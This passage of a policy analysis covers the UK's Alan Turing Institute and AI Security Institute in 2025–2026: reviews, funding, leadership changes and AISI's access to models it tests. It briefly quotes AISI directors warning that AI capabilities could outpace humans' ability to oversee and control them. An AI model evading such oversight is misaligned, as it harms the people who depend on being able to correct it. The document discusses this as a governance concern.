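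Kyle's rule for choosing projects could not settle these cases. He told the Turing to do what companies and individual universities would not, and the government had given AISI nearly the same rule in 2023. The rule steers both institutes away from work that industry and academia would do, but it doesn't stop them from duplicating each other's work. Some overlap would be useful, since two teams can catch each other's mistakes, but somebody has to know that it is happening. The new working group could have kept track of it, although The Stack described its members only as government officials and Turing staff. None of the widely quoted passages of Kyle's letter mentions AISI. The two redirections brought the institutes closer in subject matter and gave them more partners in common, without any announced arrangement for working together.

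### Break up the Turing, rebuild it or leave it alone

In the spring, Chalmers had already argued that if the government reconsidered the Turing, there was a strong case for keeping CETaS, "potentially as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute". He said that CETaS followed frontier research and gave specific advice, and that a public body had obvious advantages in working with the intelligence agencies. A security researcher at Google DeepMind told him that CETaS was "the best bit of Turing". Chalmers suggested that think tanks could do the ethics work and universities with links to hospitals could do the health research.

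Chalmers relied heavily on unnamed insiders, but at least one opponent of a defence-only institute shared his opinion of the security work. The blog post *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025) acknowledged that the Turing's defence programme had always been strong, as far as outsiders could know, and its other work uneven. But it called putting everything into defence, and using the core grant to enforce this, "simply asset stripping". This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the plan reform, but it doesn't show that the other programmes deserved to stay together. A harder problem for Chalmers is where to put his sister body. CETaS can criticise government policy from inside a charity, and moving into the ministry beside AISI might make that more difficult.

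By August, Chalmers was interested in a well-funded institute for defence technology, which would do its own research on drones, electronic warfare and sensors. His best evidence was a parliamentary committee's finding that few of the Ministry of Defence's AI projects had got beyond small experiments. Such an institute would build equipment, so it would overlap with AISI less than CETaS does. But Chalmers thought there was only a slim chance of this happening, because ministers could not force the Turing to change and its university funders were unlikely to help.

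The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted to go further. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025), it argued that ministers should have the Turing "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", with new leadership and governance, because the institute had spread itself too thinly and fallen behind frontier research. The Turing was cutting most of its projects, which made it hard to deny that it had spread itself too thinly. The think tank's complaint that the Turing had ignored defence is much weaker, because the institute already had centres for defence AI, cyber defence and security policy, and Chalmers considered this its best work.

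Others thought Kyle was adding to a crowded field. Christian de Vartavan, an associate of the parliamentary group on AI, argued this in September in Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*. Britain already had the Turing's own defence research centre, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, a defence innovation body and AISI. Defence work also needs security-cleared staff and special infrastructure, and de Vartavan thought a converted civilian institute was ill-equipped to provide them.

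The list is less persuasive than it looks. AISI tests other people's models and does not develop weapons or military software, so it cannot replace a defence laboratory. The Turing's presence on the list also suggests that a civilian institute can do such work after all. De Vartavan proposed a purpose-built organisation for defence AI, which would have added another body to the list. In the comments on the article, one reader asked why Dstl did not already do the job, and another suggested the government might close the Turing because other organisations could take on much of its public work. A third replied that adding a group to an existing organisation is quicker and less risky than founding a new one, which is a good practical argument for Kyle's approach.

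Wendy Hall, the co-chair of the 2017 review, warned that the change would leave Britain without a national AI institute. In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), a member of staff gave the best reason for this worry, which was that AI is valuable because people can apply it in many fields, and a national institute should work at that scale. The department replied that the Turing depended heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have some input. Public funding justifies a say in the institute's priorities, but it doesn't show that a narrower institute can still serve the whole country. The October programme answered the worry better because it kept two large civilian fields, though only on terms acceptable to ministers or other funders. In 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*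 put the emphasis back on resilience, security and defence.

Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI, was most concerned about losing the Turing's advice on ethics and regulation. He wanted a body that could give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, though he did not object to defence work as such. He had reason to worry, because the Turing's leaders had reportedly told staff that ministers were not interested in its work on digital society and policy, months after AISI had dropped its work on bias.

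Chalmers replied that the Turing's ethics work mostly restated familiar problems, and that many think tanks could do the same. But he praised the Vector Institute in Toronto for building an open tool that detects and corrects bias in training data, and said a national institute could make practical contributions of this kind. His complaint about quality is compatible with Clement-Jones's wish for independent advice from a body with national standing. Outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute could offer the independence. Kyle's department had kept the work on bias for itself, so the officials responsible for that work also answered to the minister promoting AI.

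## Reviews, funding and roles in government, 2026

In 2026 UKRI pressed the Turing to settle on a single mission, while ministers gave AISI more funding and more responsibilities. Both institutes changed leaders, and a new prime minister broke up the department that had created AISI.

### The midterm review of the Turing

In April, two years into the Turing's five-year core grant of £100 million, UKRI published the findings of an independent midterm review. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". Strategic alignment means, roughly, how well the institute's research matches what the country needs. The panel's complaint was therefore that the Turing had no clear purpose to explain its choice of research.

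The most important of the five recommendations was a "single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". The panel also wanted the Turing to choose its projects more openly and improve its governance, to bring back outside scientific advice, and to give important partners a voice on its board. Finally, it asked the institute to agree with EPSRC how to measure value for money.

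Peter Kyle had wanted much the same mission in 2025, but he could only put a proposal to the trustees. UKRI controls the core grant, so its recommendation was harder to refuse. Charlotte Deane, the senior UKRI official responsible for AI, said acting in the national interest meant "being prepared to make difficult changes".

The new mission is broader than it sounds, because "resilience" can cover almost anything that keeps a country running, including forecasts of dangerous weather. In October the Turing still listed environment and sustainability among its main research areas, alongside defence and national security and fundamental research in AI. These areas seem compatible with the panel's wording, though only if "single purpose" is read generously.

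George Williamson, the new chief executive, was responsible for carrying this out. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported that he would start in May, which left him about four months to write the plan that UKRI wanted by September. The plan had to include measures of success, and UKRI promised to have it independently assessed.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported an encouraging result for Williamson: reviewers had found "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This is some way short of calling its value for money satisfactory. Half a year is also too short a time to show whether new research is worthwhile, so the reviewers must have relied mainly on the plan and early changes in how the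 Turing was run.

### What the mission means in practice

The Turing's job advertisements illustrate the mission more concretely. In July it began looking for a chief scientific officer eligible for Developed Vetting, the security clearance for people who regularly handle top-secret material. This requirement probably rules out many good foreign scientists, and it is striking for the senior scientific post at a charity that universities founded to do data science. The new officer would also convene a scientific advisory board, one way to meet the panel's request for outside advice. Of the six vacancies advertised at the time, three were in defence and national security and two were in the environment programme.

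On 23 October the Turing advertised for a scientist to lead its work on "sovereign" language models, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, the team will train models from scratch at "medium" scale. It will also work on distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and on models that can run on limited hardware. Some of the work may take place in classified settings.

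The aim is to have models that British organisations can use when they cannot send their data to a foreign supplier, or when the supplier might cut them off, rather than to match the leading American laboratories. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported that Williamson had made this argument publicly a fortnight earlier. *Locked in*, from the think tank IPPR, also describes losing access to critical systems as "a realistic possibility", and points out that the United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI.

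A medium-sized British model would partly address this worry. It might be good enough to search a ministry's secret files or to run on a military vehicle with no internet connection, but it would be a poor substitute for a frontier model in demanding software or scientific work. Distillation also needs a larger model to learn from, and the best candidates are foreign, although nobody can switch off a model that the Turing has already downloaded.

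The advertisement also brings the Turing closer to AISI's work, with a promise of "independent evaluation" and a claim that reliance on external models limits Britain's ability to scrutinise frontier systems. That claim is only partly right. Researchers who build models learn a great deal about how they fail, and can inspect every stage of the training. But a British model, however good, does not help anyone test an unreleased American one, because the tester needs access to the American model.

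### AISI's place in a reorganised government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He immediately merged DSIT with the business and trade department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government, and that experts were divided about the changes.

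It is unclear where this left AISI. At the end of November its website still called it a research organisation within DSIT, a department that no longer existed under that name. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, seems the most likely department to have taken over AI policy. It was the lead publisher for AISI's main autumn appointment, for a package of AI security measures in October, and for a speech on AI safety by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now has a seat in Cabinet. But the culture department also put its name to the October measures, as did the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade to the speech. A ministry can publish an announcement without employing the people concerned, so these publications do not settle which department is formally responsible for AISI.

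AISI's leadership also changed. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment of Henry de Zoete as director. De Zoete had advised the government on AI, played a key part in setting up AISI, and earlier founded a company that helped households with their bills. Nate Burnikell, another policy adviser, joined the leadership at the same time.

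A month later Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, stepped back from both jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a new body under the prime minister that shares only its name with the Taskforce of 2023. Her new roles keep some of the direct link to Downing Street that her old ones gave AISI, but the institute lost a full-time senior engineer in a year when its work was growing.

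### Which institute leads on frontier AI

One can compare the two institutes' standing by their access to unreleased models, briefings to ministers, new funding and mentions in government plans.

AISI clearly leads the Turing in access to models. Companies let it test their systems before release, and Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri say these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The Turing's annual report for 2023–24 described no such access, and its October advertisement presents dependence on other people's models as an unsolved problem.

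The prime minister also listens to AISI. On 29 November its directors gave Burnham their assessment of where AI was heading (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and then published all four pages. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*)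 and saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham told the committee that AISI was "a global asset" and presented four principles for governing AI: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. The letter, sent to him on a Sunday, was quoted in Parliament the next day, which is rare for a research organisation. It was one of several influences on him. He had also spoken to other leaders and to the AI companies, and some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

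Funding follows the same pattern. On 23 October, the day the Turing advertised for its language model scientist, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million. That is more than the Turing's core grant for five years, although the annual gap is harder to work out because AISI's money may also cover several years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to spot biological dangers early and track their spread. This work falls under national resilience, the first item in the Turing's new mission, but ministers again chose to announce a new body. The Turing may still take part.

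The government also gave AISI new tasks. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 12 October, said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies that governments usually plan for. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) added that AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping technical standards. The main measures in the October package did not include a role for the Turing.

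All these signs therefore indicate that AISI leads on frontier AI, but they are a poor guide to who leads in the rest of the field. AISI does not forecast sea ice or design sensors for the armed forces, and UKRI based its plan for the Turing on the assumption that someone should do this work.

### Testing by permission

AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model, so its lead depends on the goodwill of a few American companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The October announcement referred to this only indirectly, saying that AISI was testing the latest models after work with developers "and the US Government".

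The interruption was short, but new models now appear so often that even a few weeks can matter, and the White House could ask again. Later that month, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's magazine, The House. Taylor wrote that the institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but was "treading a delicate path" as more people called for regulation.

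In his speech, Narayan unintentionally made a case for giving AISI legal powers. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has the reverse problem, with more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the changes he had in mind for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concern the protection of essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. They would not give AISI a right to test models before release. The government's January 2025 promise to make AISI a statutory body would not by itself create that right either, since Parliament can put an organisation on a legal footing without letting it demand anything from companies.

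Burnham's principles go further, at least as stated. He wants independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and has suggested that some might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked him whether the companies would agree to this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried. This suggests that some of them would accept some rules, but gives little indication of whether they would accept a British inspector with a right of entry.

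For now Burnham is concentrating on an international agreement. He told the committee that his four principles should start "a conversation about global guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his case for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

There is a good argument for this approach. If a British law had required companies to hand over their models in September, the companies would have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and might have delayed their British releases. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, so a legal power would have strengthened AISI's claim to the models without guaranteeing access. But the United States is a member of the G20, so an international agreement would need the consent of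 the government that interrupted AISI's access. It could also take years, and until then AISI would have to keep on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and other countries' institutes use it. It could also help define what the government should require from firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet the standard. They also want AISI to take up neglected research problems, such as how to verify claims about the way a company trained or tested a model.

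This plan is sensible as long as AISI keeps enough people for its own tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge the risk that it won't. Their advice that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder comes late, since it already awards millions of pounds in grants. The plan also needs ministers to widen AISI's remit, and it would not restore access if the White House intervened again.

Burnham's four principles include no role for the Turing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk science, rather than the Turing as AISI's partner for the research. They also argue that no other public body is better placed than AISI to handle assurance. That is probably true of frontier models but less clearly true in defence, where CETaS has already studied what buyers of assurance need and the Turing is hiring people with the clearance to work on secret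 systems.
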